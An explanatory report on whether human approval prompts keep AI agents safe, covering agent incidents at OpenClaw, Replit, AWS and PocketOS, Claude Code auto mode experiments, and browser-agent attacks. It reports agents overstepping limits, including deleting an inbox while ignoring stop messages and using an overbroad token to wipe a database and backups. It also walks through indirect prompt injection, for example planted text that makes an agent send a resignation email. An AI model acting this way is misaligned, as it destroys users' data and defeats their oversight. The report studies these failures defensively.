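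The screenshot shows Yue trying and failing to stop the agent from her phone. At 6:00 pm she asked it what it was doing. At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 "Stop don't do anything" and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands, including one labelled "Nuclear option" that would trash everything older than 15 February except messages on a list to keep. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that Yue ran to the computer and killed every process on it. The commands in the screenshot targeted only part of the inbox, although Goldman writes that the agent deleted all of it.

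The person watching live was an expert and saw the problem as it happened, but she had no control that worked from where she was. According to Tom's Hardware, readers told her that OpenClaw has a built-in response to a plain "stop" message. If they were right, the program would have acted on that one word, but it passed her longer messages to the model as ordinary conversation. Few people in a hurry would think to try a shorter message.

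Yue called it a "rookie mistake", but weeks of testing is more care than most users take. The test inbox was too small to trigger compaction, so testing on it could not have revealed this failure. Afterwards the agent wrote "I violated it" and promised that it would not happen again. That promise is also text in a conversation, so another compaction could remove it unless the software stores it somewhere else.

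A copy of OpenClaw's documentation dated 21 February, two days before Yue's post, describes approvals enforced by the computer running the agent. If a command needs a prompt and the approval app is unavailable, OpenClaw refuses the command by default. According to documentation from that spring, however, OpenClaw normally runs commands without prompts when a single trusted person operates it. The documentation calls this setting "YOLO mode" and describes it as "intentional UX", meaning a deliberate design choice for the user experience. It is unclear how Yue had configured OpenClaw, but she was typing refusals while the commands ran, so a prompt before each deletion would almost certainly have stopped them.

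Even enforced approval depends on what the user approves. Yue's agent searched her mail through a program called gog. If a user permanently allows gog because searching is harmless, and the rule covers the whole program, the user has also approved deletion if gog can delete. OpenClaw's documentation describes a strict mode that addresses a similar problem. Programs such as Python can run any code they are given, so in this mode a command that passes code to one of them needs approval every time.

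OpenClaw later added an "auto" mode, in which a second model approves low-risk commands and sends the rest to a person for approval. These requests can go to Slack, Telegram or iMessage, so a user away from the computer can receive them on a phone.

### Why telling an agent to ask is not enough

Requested approval works only if the model still has the instruction, recognises that the action falls under it, and complies. Yue's agent no longer had the instruction. Lemkin's agent cited the rule in replit.md after breaking it, so a clearer rule might not have helped. Enforced approval doesn't depend on the model meeting these conditions, as long as the agent cannot change the settings that enforce it.

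An agent that asks for approval nine times in ten may not be safe enough, because its failures to ask are unlikely to be random. Compaction happens in long tasks with a lot of material, which are often the tasks where an agent can do the most damage.

Enforced approval can also miss harmful actions, as Magentic-UI's guard can. But a developer can inspect a rule that holds every deletion for approval and test it on a small inbox, and the rule will work the same way on a large one.

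### The AWS disruption

The evidence is less clear for Kiro, a coding agent that Amazon launched in July 2025. That December, a service run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, failed in part of mainland China. Employees told the Financial Times that Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on, causing a 13-hour outage, according to Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*.

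Amazon published a rebuttal blaming "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It says the interruption was brief, affected only AWS Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending, in one of 39 regions, and prompted no customer inquiries. Amazon argues that any developer tool, or a person typing commands, could have caused the same problem. In the rebuttal, Amazon does not deny that Kiro deleted the environment or say how long the service was down.

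The Financial Times also reported an earlier outage involving another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon responded that this incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. Its later rebuttal went further, calling the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false".

Amazon told the Financial Times, in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, that Kiro by default "requests authorisation before taking any action", but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". According to Briefly, Kiro's changes normally need sign-off from two people, and the agent had the same permissions as its operator. In its rebuttal, Amazon did not say whether the engineer approved the deletion, had turned the prompts off, or never saw one.

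Without that detail, nobody outside Amazon can tell whether one more prompt would have helped. If the engineer did approve the deletion, requiring approval failed to prevent it. A colleague might still have asked why a system that customers were using had to be deleted. Amazon seems to agree that a second person is worth having, since it added mandatory peer review for access to production systems, among other safeguards.

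### The case for narrower permissions and better backups

Amazon's explanation fits a wider view that the main fault in these incidents was the access the agents had. Bradley (2025) argued this in *Replit AI* soon after Lemkin's loss, under the heading "The risk isn't (just) AI". A developer whose computer has direct access to live data can also lose that data to a virus, or by forgetting which database is open. Lemkin came to a similar view, warning that users should be completely sure what data an agent can touch, because it will touch it.

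In the rule for when a prompt is worthwhile, *p* × *r* × *L* > *c*, narrower permissions reduce *p*, the chance of a harmful action, and backups reduce *L*, the loss. Neither takes up the user's attention each time the agent acts. If *p* and *L* are low enough, the prompt is no longer worthwhile.

The best support for this view is an incident in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, the company's coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. The agent ran into a problem with credentials and found an access token that could do more than the company had realised. It used the token to delete the live data and the recent backups. The founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed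 Our Production Data* that this took nine seconds, far too short for live monitoring to help. The company eventually got the data back, although The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* cautions that parts of the story come from the chatbot's own account.

| Incident | Access the agent had | Access the task needed |
|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | The live database, which was also the test database | A separate test database |
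| AWS, December 2025 | An engineer's permissions, broader than expected | Unclear from public accounts |
| OpenClaw, February 2026 | Reading and deleting email | Reading email |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | A token that could delete live data and backups | The staging environment |

But somebody has to set the permissions correctly, and in three of these four cases people did not know how much access the agent had. Lemkin thought his test data was separate, Amazon had not expected the engineer's permissions to be so broad, and PocketOS misjudged how much access its token gave. An expert can set a permission correctly once, whereas approval prompts require a good decision every time, often from someone with less expertise. But a mistake in a permission can go unnoticed until an agent uses the extra access.

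Gizmodo accepts Amazon's argument that a person could have made the same error, but objects that an agent made it. That objection alone doesn't settle much, because Amazon is right to treat this as an ordinary access problem if agents delete live systems no more often than engineers with the same access. If agents do it more often, or faster than anyone can react, they need tighter limits than those engineers. According to The Decoder, Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but its rebuttal gives no figures for agents or engineers.

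Published incidents can't supply the comparison because they don't show how often agents cause damage. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker, but calculating a rate would also require the number of tasks that went well. Cyera also has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells protection against this kind of damage. Anthropic's data on harmful actions in real coding sessions is a better starting point.

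Backups are also less dependable than the argument assumes. The call that deleted PocketOS's data also deleted its backups, and Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports an outage of about 30 hours. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"; Antipov, 2026) reports that in July 2026 an agent running Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data. In October an agent reportedly deleted the final cut of an entire season of a Swedish reality competition (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). No backup can recall an email an agent has sent or undo harm to someone outside the company.

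Access limits and human approval also work well together. Yue wanted suggestions before any deletions, so her agent could have started with read-only access to her mail. After reading its list at her own pace and crossing out what she wanted to keep, she could have given it permission to delete only the messages left on the list. She would have had to make one decision, and the agent could not have deleted anything before then, even if it had lost her instruction in a compaction.

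## Asking permission for each action in Claude Code

Yue could have protected her inbox by reviewing one list, but users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally had to make dozens of decisions. By default, the program showed a permission prompt before running a command or changing a file, and it enforced the pause. In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing this default with auto mode, which checks actions automatically, after tests in which the check caught far more dangerous commands than people did.

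Those tests bear directly on the most disputed premise in the argument for human control, that a person can notice trouble in time.

### What users did with the prompts

Users approved 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses these prompts. By June, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without asking. About 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad.

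People treated plans differently. When Claude Code presented a plan for approval, users rejected it 39% of the time.

Anthropic takes this contrast as a sign that many people approve commands by reflex, but the approval rate alone can't establish that. If one command in 1,000 is harmful, a reviewer who reads every prompt and makes no mistakes would approve 99.9% of them, so a user who approves 97% might even be too strict. Developers may also reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach. Similarly, Magentic-UI's users edited plans to add their own preferences. A request to run the project's tests rarely leaves much to disagree about.

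Developers' own accounts are better evidence of inattention. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 people who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes and 67% among the rest, a gap small enough to be chance. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who didn't (70% against 43%). This association remained when Wu's team adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect both how many problems they hear of and how many prompts they answer.

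The same record of approvals can have several causes. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. How closely people checked an action depended on its risk and scope, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent, and how much time they had. Salerno's team advises designers not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, since it may only reflect fatigue. A tool that learned from such approvals would ask for permission even less often.

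Some prompts also give people very little to review. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the user approved a prompt that showed a command but not its effect on the files (a few reports involved both). For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do.

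### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), published before auto mode existed, reported that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of their sessions. By the time they had completed 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (the stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5% for new users.

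Anthropic's explanation is that people move from approving each action to monitoring the agent as it works and stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder was more skeptical, and reported that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". They still leave about 91% of turns uninterrupted. If their turns also contain more actions because the agent doesn't stop for approval, interruptions per action may not have risen at all. The figures also compare accounts of different ages, and people who disliked the agent's work probably stopped using it long before their 750th session.

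Most interruptions have little to do with danger. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Similarly, 65% of developers in Wu's survey said they step in when the agent misunderstands the task or heads in the wrong direction, while 34% cited a risky or destructive command. Live monitoring is evidently good for steering agents but much weaker as protection against a sudden deletion like the one at PocketOS.

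People also get involved when Claude Code asks them for clarification. On complex tasks, it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic warns against overinterpreting this, because the agent may be asking unnecessary questions or stopping at the wrong moments.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Measuring how many dangerous commands people catch requires showing them a command known to be dangerous. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, which contained none of their own code. They knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt was changed, so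 nothing dangerous ran.

The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, a catch rate of 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and that the testers refused 6 that auto mode allowed. The other two figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
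|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If the testers and auto mode had both reviewed every command and either could stop it, they would have caught 943, or 89.6%. That rate is 76 percentage points higher than the testers' alone and 0.6 points higher than auto mode's alone.

The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. They would have caught about 16 if they had done as well on these commands as they did overall. Whatever made a command look acceptable to the model seems to have made it look acceptable to people as well.

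The testers' catch rate also fell as sessions went on, while auto mode's stayed flat. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. Approval fatigue would produce this decline, but it may not account for all of it. People who click through prompts without reading reach their fiftieth sooner, so the late group may include more testers who were careless from the start.

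Fatigue within a session can't be the whole explanation, because five out of six testers approved the command even when it came early. They may have brought a habit of approving prompts from their ordinary work, or failed to understand what the command would do. They may also not have cared, because the computer wasn't theirs and they could reasonably assume that an exercise set up by a research company would do no real damage. A developer whose own database is at risk has more reason to read the prompt.

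Low stakes don't always produce such poor results. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the agent had been asked to do. These participants also had nothing of their own to lose, yet those who were asked to approve each action blocked about 60% of the overreach. An automated review of each action blocked about 54%, so this study did not show the large advantage that Anthropic found for its check.

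Yan's participants had an easier job than Anthropic's testers. They judged everyday actions such as purchases, messages and deletions, and had practiced on examples of each kind. They answered at most 18 prompts and should have stopped more than a third of the actions. Anthropic's testers had to spot one bad command among possibly dozens of routine ones, which is closer to a developer's real work. The 13.6% figure is probably a good reason to worry about long runs of technical prompts, but it doesn't measure how well people can oversee agents in general.

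The experiment also doesn't measure false alarms. Only dangerous commands counted toward the score, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Auto mode's usefulness depends on how it handles harmless commands as well.

### How auto mode decides

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to "clean up old branches", meaning abandoned lines of work in a project's code. In auto mode, the agent can read and search files without a check, since this changes nothing. It can also edit files inside the project folder, where the developer can review the changes with version control, software that keeps earlier versions of the code. A language model with written instructions checks most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the folder.

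According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the check receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Anthropic left out the explanations so that they could not lead the check to a bad decision. It left out the results because an attacker could plant instructions in them. A separate filter scans those results and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

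The check has more than twenty default rules against actions such as destroying data, sending it to untrusted places, weakening security or skipping a review. It then tests whether an exception applies and whether the user authorised the action. The check should block an agent that tries to delete branches from the shared server, because the developer may have meant only the branches on their own computer. It should also block an agent that hits a login error and starts searching for other credentials, which is roughly how the PocketOS deletion began.

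Each decision can take two stages. A quick first pass answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model reasons about that action in a second pass before deciding. In Anthropic's tests in March, the first pass wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions, and the second pass reduced this to 0.4%. But the second pass also let more harmful actions through. On 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, the miss rate rose from 6.6% after the first pass to 17% after both. With so few cases, the true miss rate after both passes could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

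In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checking model had correctly identified the danger but misclassified the user's consent. For example, a user might say "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of code changes submitted for review), and the model might wrongly treat this as permission for the agent to overwrite the code's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the model's instructions but found no fix that was worth its side effects.

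When the check blocks something, the agent receives the reason and usually tries a safer route or asks the user. In one case inside Anthropic, an upload of a report to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. The check blocked this and prompted the user to decide what to do next. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to permission prompts. If it is running unattended, it stops instead.

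So the user learns about some of the actions that the check blocked, but not about those it wrongly allowed. In auto mode, none of the 116 dangerous commands that the check missed in the experiment would have produced a prompt, so the user could have stopped them only by watching the agent and interrupting in time. When a prompt does appear, the user can still approve an action that the check was right to block. Anthropic has limited this risk for one type of action, sending code or secrets to an outside destination. The check should never approve this, so a user who wants to do it has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

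Anthropic introduced auto mode as an option in March 2026 and made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August. On 22 October it announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that by 12 November, interactive Claude Code sessions started in auto mode on every plan. Sessions run from a script or under a configuration for US health-privacy law still started with manual approval.

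The test results that Anthropic published with the change all concern Claude Code. They are weaker evidence for the other apps, whose users may not be developers and whose agents may do very different work.

### Harm in real sessions and Apollo Research's attacks

Anthropic also looked for harm in real work, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It included only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10. The first measured the severity of the harm, with 0 for something like overwriting a scratch file, 7 for deleting rows from a live database, and 10 for irreversible harm to a whole company. The second measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

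Among flagged sessions, harm that the user had not explicitly requested reached a severity of 7 or above in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These people had something to lose, which answers one objection to the experiment, but they also chose their own mode. Someone about to change a live database has good reason to choose manual approval, and a mistake in that work is more likely to count as serious. The manual sessions could therefore contain more serious harm even if the prompts prevented some. Other differences may bias the comparison in favour of manual approval. For example, auto mode sessions tend to run longer without a pause, which gives the agent more opportunities to cause harm.

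The way sessions were flagged could also distort the comparison. If a blocked attempt can get a session flagged, auto mode would have more flagged sessions in which nothing harmful happened, and its percentage would fall even if users were no safer. Anthropic's announcement gives neither the number of sessions in each group nor the rules for flagging them. It is also unclear how many of the harmful actions in "manual" sessions produced a prompt, because many users had rules that let commands run without asking. The percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how often agents do damage overall.

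Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the check in a two-week pilot by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Some imitated general failures, some were attempts to steal data, and others posed safety-related threats. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had succeeded. Anthropic then strengthened the check, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo tested the revised check on a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

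The check caught about half of the unseen attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

This test is fairer than most because Anthropic could not have tuned the check to the unseen set. But like Magentic-UI's test, it doesn't include an attacker who keeps rewording the attack, as a real one would. Anthropic warns that 7% is not the miss rate in ordinary use, since the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. Ordinary overreach may be harder to detect, since the check missed 17% of the real cases in March, which involved an agent trying to help.

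### When the user has not stated the limits

Auto mode does much worse when a request doesn't make clear what it allows. In *Measuring the Permission Gate* (spring 2026), Ji, Li and colleagues tested it on 253 state-changing actions from 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks. It missed 81.0% of the actions that exceeded the user's authority. The researchers see no contradiction with Anthropic's 17%, because their workload differs so much from ordinary use.

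In November, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used the same tasks to find out why such checks fail. Claude Code's check approved 13 of the 24 out-of-scope actions that its agent proposed (54%) and blocked 37% of the legitimate ones, so it barely distinguished between the two. Among rival products, Codex's check approved 93% of out-of-scope actions and Qwen Code's approved 80%.

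In one task, the user asked an agent to delete old files from a series of experiments but didn't say that it should delete only the user's own files. The agent proposed deleting another person's files, and the check approved this. Across the three products, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor the agent's tool results. Using a stronger model did not reliably help, which is unsurprising if only the user knew the missing information.

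Yang's team then briefly stated the limits in each request, such as whose files the agent could delete and from which project. This had a large effect on Claude Code's check.

| Claude Code's check, same recorded actions | Original request | Limits stated |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope actions approved | 67% | 8% |
| Legitimate actions blocked | 42% | 2% |

The 67% comes from running the check a second time on the same 24 actions. It missed 13 the first time and 16 the second, so its answers are also somewhat inconsistent.

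The statements helped the agents even more. When all three repeated the tasks from the beginning with the limits stated, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. The share of tasks that Claude Code left in the correct final state rose from 25% to 94%.

Yang and colleagues wrote their statements from the benchmark's answers, so the statements were complete. Real users will forget things, and nobody has tested how well the checks work when the limits are incomplete or wrong. Even so, the results support the premise that the user knows what was authorised, and they suggest that it is better to ask at the start of a task. A user who writes "only my files" at the start sets a limit that covers every later deletion. The users who rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans also stepped in early enough for a correction to shape all the work that followed.

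### The dispute over replacing human approval

Anthropic studied its own product and has reasons to want fewer interruptions. It reports that auto mode users among its business customers ship about 25% more pull requests. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's site, adds that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. The results may still be right, but no outside group has yet repeated the experiment with developers working on their own code.

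In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the developer Simon Willison (2026) agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps is clearly not going to make them safe, but notes that the check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He worries more about planted instructions, and wants independent confirmation of the commissioned tests in which every such attack on auto mode failed. He imagines a software package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch some files before running tests, using a second package that steals data. The command would look like ordinary preparation, and Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could stop it. He would rather run agents without access to anything that could do harm.

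Anthropic's experiment also didn't measure how well people review the prompts they get in auto mode. Its testers answered a stream of prompts, whereas an auto mode user gets one only after a series of blocks or when the agent asks for help. Those prompts are rarer and each is more likely to matter, so users' catch rate might be well above 13.6%.

Fewer prompts don't guarantee better decisions. Another group in Yan's experiment set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. This reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but the group blocked only about 40% of the overreach, 20 percentage points less than the people who answered every prompt. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most of the decisions. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead, people had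 approved 133. Yan concludes that user-written rules did not by themselves give stronger protection.

Many security specialists also want to move people away from overseeing individual actions, partly because there will be so many agents. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) predicts that companies will deploy them by the thousands. ASIS International's *The Authority Gap Why Human Oversight Fails Agentic Workforce* proposes that people instead audit the rules and guardrails that agents work under. It argues that a security strategy has already failed if it relies on a person spotting a tiny deviation in a 10,000-line log.

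Another argument against human approval is that it takes too long. *Humans Can’t Keep Up With AI Agents And Shouldn’t Try* (Witts, 2026) quotes Francis deSousa, the chief operating officer of Google Cloud, who told a security conference in March that a human in the loop is often "just too slow when you have an agentic attack". He was talking about defending networks against attackers who use AI, where a break-in can take thirty seconds. The argument doesn't apply as well to coding prompts, because a developer's agent can usually wait a minute for an answer.

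Few of these specialists want to remove people altogether. IANS Research's *Black Hat* (2026) reports that speakers at Black Hat, a security conference held in August, recommended automating reversible, high-volume defensive work and keeping human approval for high-risk actions. The analyst Jon Oltsik told SiliconANGLE that organisations need to be "much more sensitive to where the human in the loop takes place", and that people will still be needed to make decisions.

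Anthropic also still recommends that users review Claude's actions when they make high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on. In March it called auto mode "not a drop-in replacement" for careful human review of such work, and conceded that auto mode might be worse for someone who actually checks every action.

Some of the customers Vorwerck interviewed set similar limits. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, uses auto mode for most tasks but checks each action by hand when he works on production infrastructure. Kai Zhou at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, reads the agent's comments on colleagues' code before they go out. Evan Magnussen at Garner Health has configured auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages. These limits cover actions that are hard to undo or that affect someone else. Anthropic chose these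 customers for publication, so they aren't a representative sample.

This division of work depends on people reading the important prompts more carefully than Anthropic's testers read theirs. In Wu's survey, 65% of developers wanted agents to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. But at least one in five said they often approve changes to infrastructure, databases or production settings without close review.

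## Browser agents, deceptive pages and hidden instructions

Unlike a coding agent, which mostly reads files written by its user or the user's colleagues, a browser agent reads pages written by strangers, some of whom gain if it does the wrong thing. They can plant instructions for the agent to follow, or lay out a page so that the agent picks the option that suits the site, as a hurried shopper might.

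### How indirect prompt injection works

Suppose a user asks a browser agent to find a lentil soup recipe and put the ingredients on her shopping list. As a prank, the owner of a recipe site has used white text on a white background to tell AI assistants to include three tins of pineapple.

1. The agent opens the page, and the program that runs the agent copies the page's text, white line included, into the model's input.
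2. The input now contains the developer's instructions, the user's request and the recipe, one after another.
3. The model chooses its next action on the basis of all this text. If it treats the white line as part of its job, it asks the program to add lentils, onions and three tins of pineapple.
4. The program adds them. It receives only the model's request and cannot tell whose words led to it.
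5. The user finds pineapple on her list, perhaps with no explanation.

An agent that works from screenshots would miss white text on a white background, but the prankster could put the same line in a visible comment under the recipe.

Ordinary software can keep instructions and data apart. A spreadsheet, for example, does not carry out a sentence typed into a cell. A language model, however, receives both as a single text. Developers can mark where the web page begins and train the model to disregard commands after that point, but the model still has to read the page to do its work. Because its resistance is learned in training, an attacker can look for wording that the training didn't cover.

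The agent also cannot ignore every instruction on a page. It could not order groceries if it refused to follow "Enter your postcode to see delivery times" because the instruction came from the website rather than the user.

Instructions planted in content that an agent reads can cause serious harm. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes training a model to attack the agent in Atlas, the company's web browser. The attacking model proposed an injection, revised it based on how a simulated copy of the agent reasoned and acted in response, and tried again. One of the resulting attacks was an email telling the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the resignation instead of writing the reply.

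OpenAI retrained the agent against attacks of this kind. Its agents should ask before sending an email, but it is unclear from the post whether the user in this demonstration would have seen such a request.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the trickery con artists use on people, rather than crude commands.

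### Dark patterns

A dark pattern is a design that misleads people through layout, wording or default settings. A shop might tick the box for marketing emails in advance, add a second item to the basket without asking, or phrase a question so that ticking "yes" means "no". All of this is visible on the page, and it contains no planted instruction for a filter to find. The site's owner may be an ordinary retailer rather than a criminal.

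In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built imitation shopping, social media and video sites, each with one of 16 dark patterns, and tested six agents on them. Four were general-purpose models connected to a browser (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash), and two were products designed for computer use (Anthropic's Claude Computer Use and OpenAI's Operator).

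All six agents resisted false urgency, shaming and claims about what other shoppers had bought, but mostly without recognising them. On a page with emotionally manipulative wording, for example, GPT-4o avoided the trap because it was picking the first reasonably priced item. That method would fail if that item were the trap.

Agents often noticed a deceptive design but didn't act on it. Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3 both noted that a box for sharing information was already ticked, but left it ticked. Claude 3.7 also noticed a duplicate item in the basket and still went on to the checkout. Tang's team attributes this to agents prioritizing finishing the task over protecting the user, especially when protection takes an extra step.

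Operator did best. It avoided 11 of the patterns by itself and stopped to ask the user in the other five, which included the ticked box, the trick question and a request to register an account.

### The controls in OpenAI's browsing agents

OpenAI released Operator as a research preview in January 2025. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) treats human controls mainly as protection against the model's own mistakes, and only as "speed bumps" for attackers.

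Before adding safeguards, OpenAI ran the model on 100 typical requests and found 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Eight were easy to reverse. The other five included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date.

OpenAI estimates that confirmations cut the risk from such mistakes by about 90%. In a test of 607 tasks, Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that called for it, so the estimate seems to assume that users catch nearly every mistake they are asked about. If they caught 70%, confirmations would stop about 64% of the harmful actions (0.92 × 0.7). Users can easily approve a reminder with the wrong date, because they have to remember the right one to notice the mistake.

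OpenAI's later browsing agents kept some of these controls and changed others.

| Control | What happens | What it is meant to stop | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | The agent asks before a purchase, an email or another consequential action | The agent's own mistakes, and the last step of an injection attack | The agent may not ask, or the user may approve a bad action |
| Watch mode | On sensitive sites such as email, the software pauses the agent if the user leaves or stops being active | Mistakes and injections where private data or money is at stake | The user may be present without paying attention |
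| Takeover or secure sign-in | The user enters the password, and the model does not see it | Exposure of the password to the agent, and so to anyone who hijacks it | The agent can still act inside the account afterwards |
| Site permission | The user approves each new website | Visits to unsafe or irrelevant sites | A hostile comment or email on an approved site |

Confirmation in these products is largely requested approval, because OpenAI trains the model to ask, whereas the software enforces watch mode.

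OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that in tests, ChatGPT agent, Operator's successor, asked for confirmation before every financial transaction and before 99.9% of high-stakes messages. These tests concerned ordinary mistakes, so they don't show how often the agent would ask after a page had told it not to. The model on its own was not a strong defence against attempts to make it fetch private data and send it out. It resisted in 67% of cases, down from 75% for the preceding version of Operator.

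An example in Operator's system card shows how asking for confirmation can help against an attacker. The user asked the agent to check her email, and one message contained an injection. The agent treated the forged claim as true. It reported an email "from you" with a link to a survey that she had supposedly asked it to complete, and asked whether to go ahead. The user knew she had sent no such email, which neither the model nor a filter could determine for certain. Because the question included the false claim, it gave her what she needed to refuse, which a bare request to open a link would not have done.

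OpenAI has since withdrawn both products. The current one is the cloud browser in ChatGPT Work, which runs on a remote computer. Under the default setting in OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, it prompts the user for approval before opening any new website, and separately before a booking, a payment or anything else that may be hard to reverse. Users can instead let ChatGPT approve websites that seem safe, or allow all websites, which OpenAI advises against.

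The help page describes no watch mode. A task can continue after the user has closed the computer, pausing only when the agent needs information, a sign-in or a confirmation. This suits users who, like several of Magentic-UI's testers, want to leave an agent running in the background. But if a hijacked agent fails to ask for confirmation, there may be nobody watching.

ChatGPT's cloud browser could not sign in to websites until 25 August 2026, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in*. Now, when the agent reaches a login page, another model checks for signs of phishing, and the user then types the password into a form that the agent's model cannot read. This protects the password better than the account, because the session persists until it expires or the user clears it, and a hijacked agent would not need the password to use the account.

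Handing control to the user can also fail for ordinary technical reasons. In MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*, the reviewer could not get the sign-in feature to work on a Mac because login panels failed to appear or the screen froze during a takeover. It worked better on an iPhone. MacStories tested the feature a day after launch, so OpenAI may have since fixed these problems.

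### People supervising an agent on deceptive pages

Tang's team also tested whether human supervision helps against dark patterns. They recruited 22 people, who each did eight tasks alone and eight while supervising Operator. The researchers did not tell them that the study was about manipulation. When supervising, participants watched recordings of Operator at work and could pause the video. Letting it play on counted as approval, and skipping the rest counted as disagreement.

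People avoided the manipulation an average of 72% of the time when alone and 85% when supervising an agent, across the 16 patterns. Tang and colleagues write that supervision helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but in their figures, avoidance was higher with supervision in ten, tied at 100% in four, and lower in two. The table shows half of the patterns, including the two where people did worse when supervising.

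| Dark pattern | Avoided by people alone | Avoided by people supervising Operator | Operator by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful default setting | 33% | 80% | Asked the user |
| Trick question | 46% | 82% | Asked the user |
| Forced disclosure of personal data | 25% | 50% | Asked the user |
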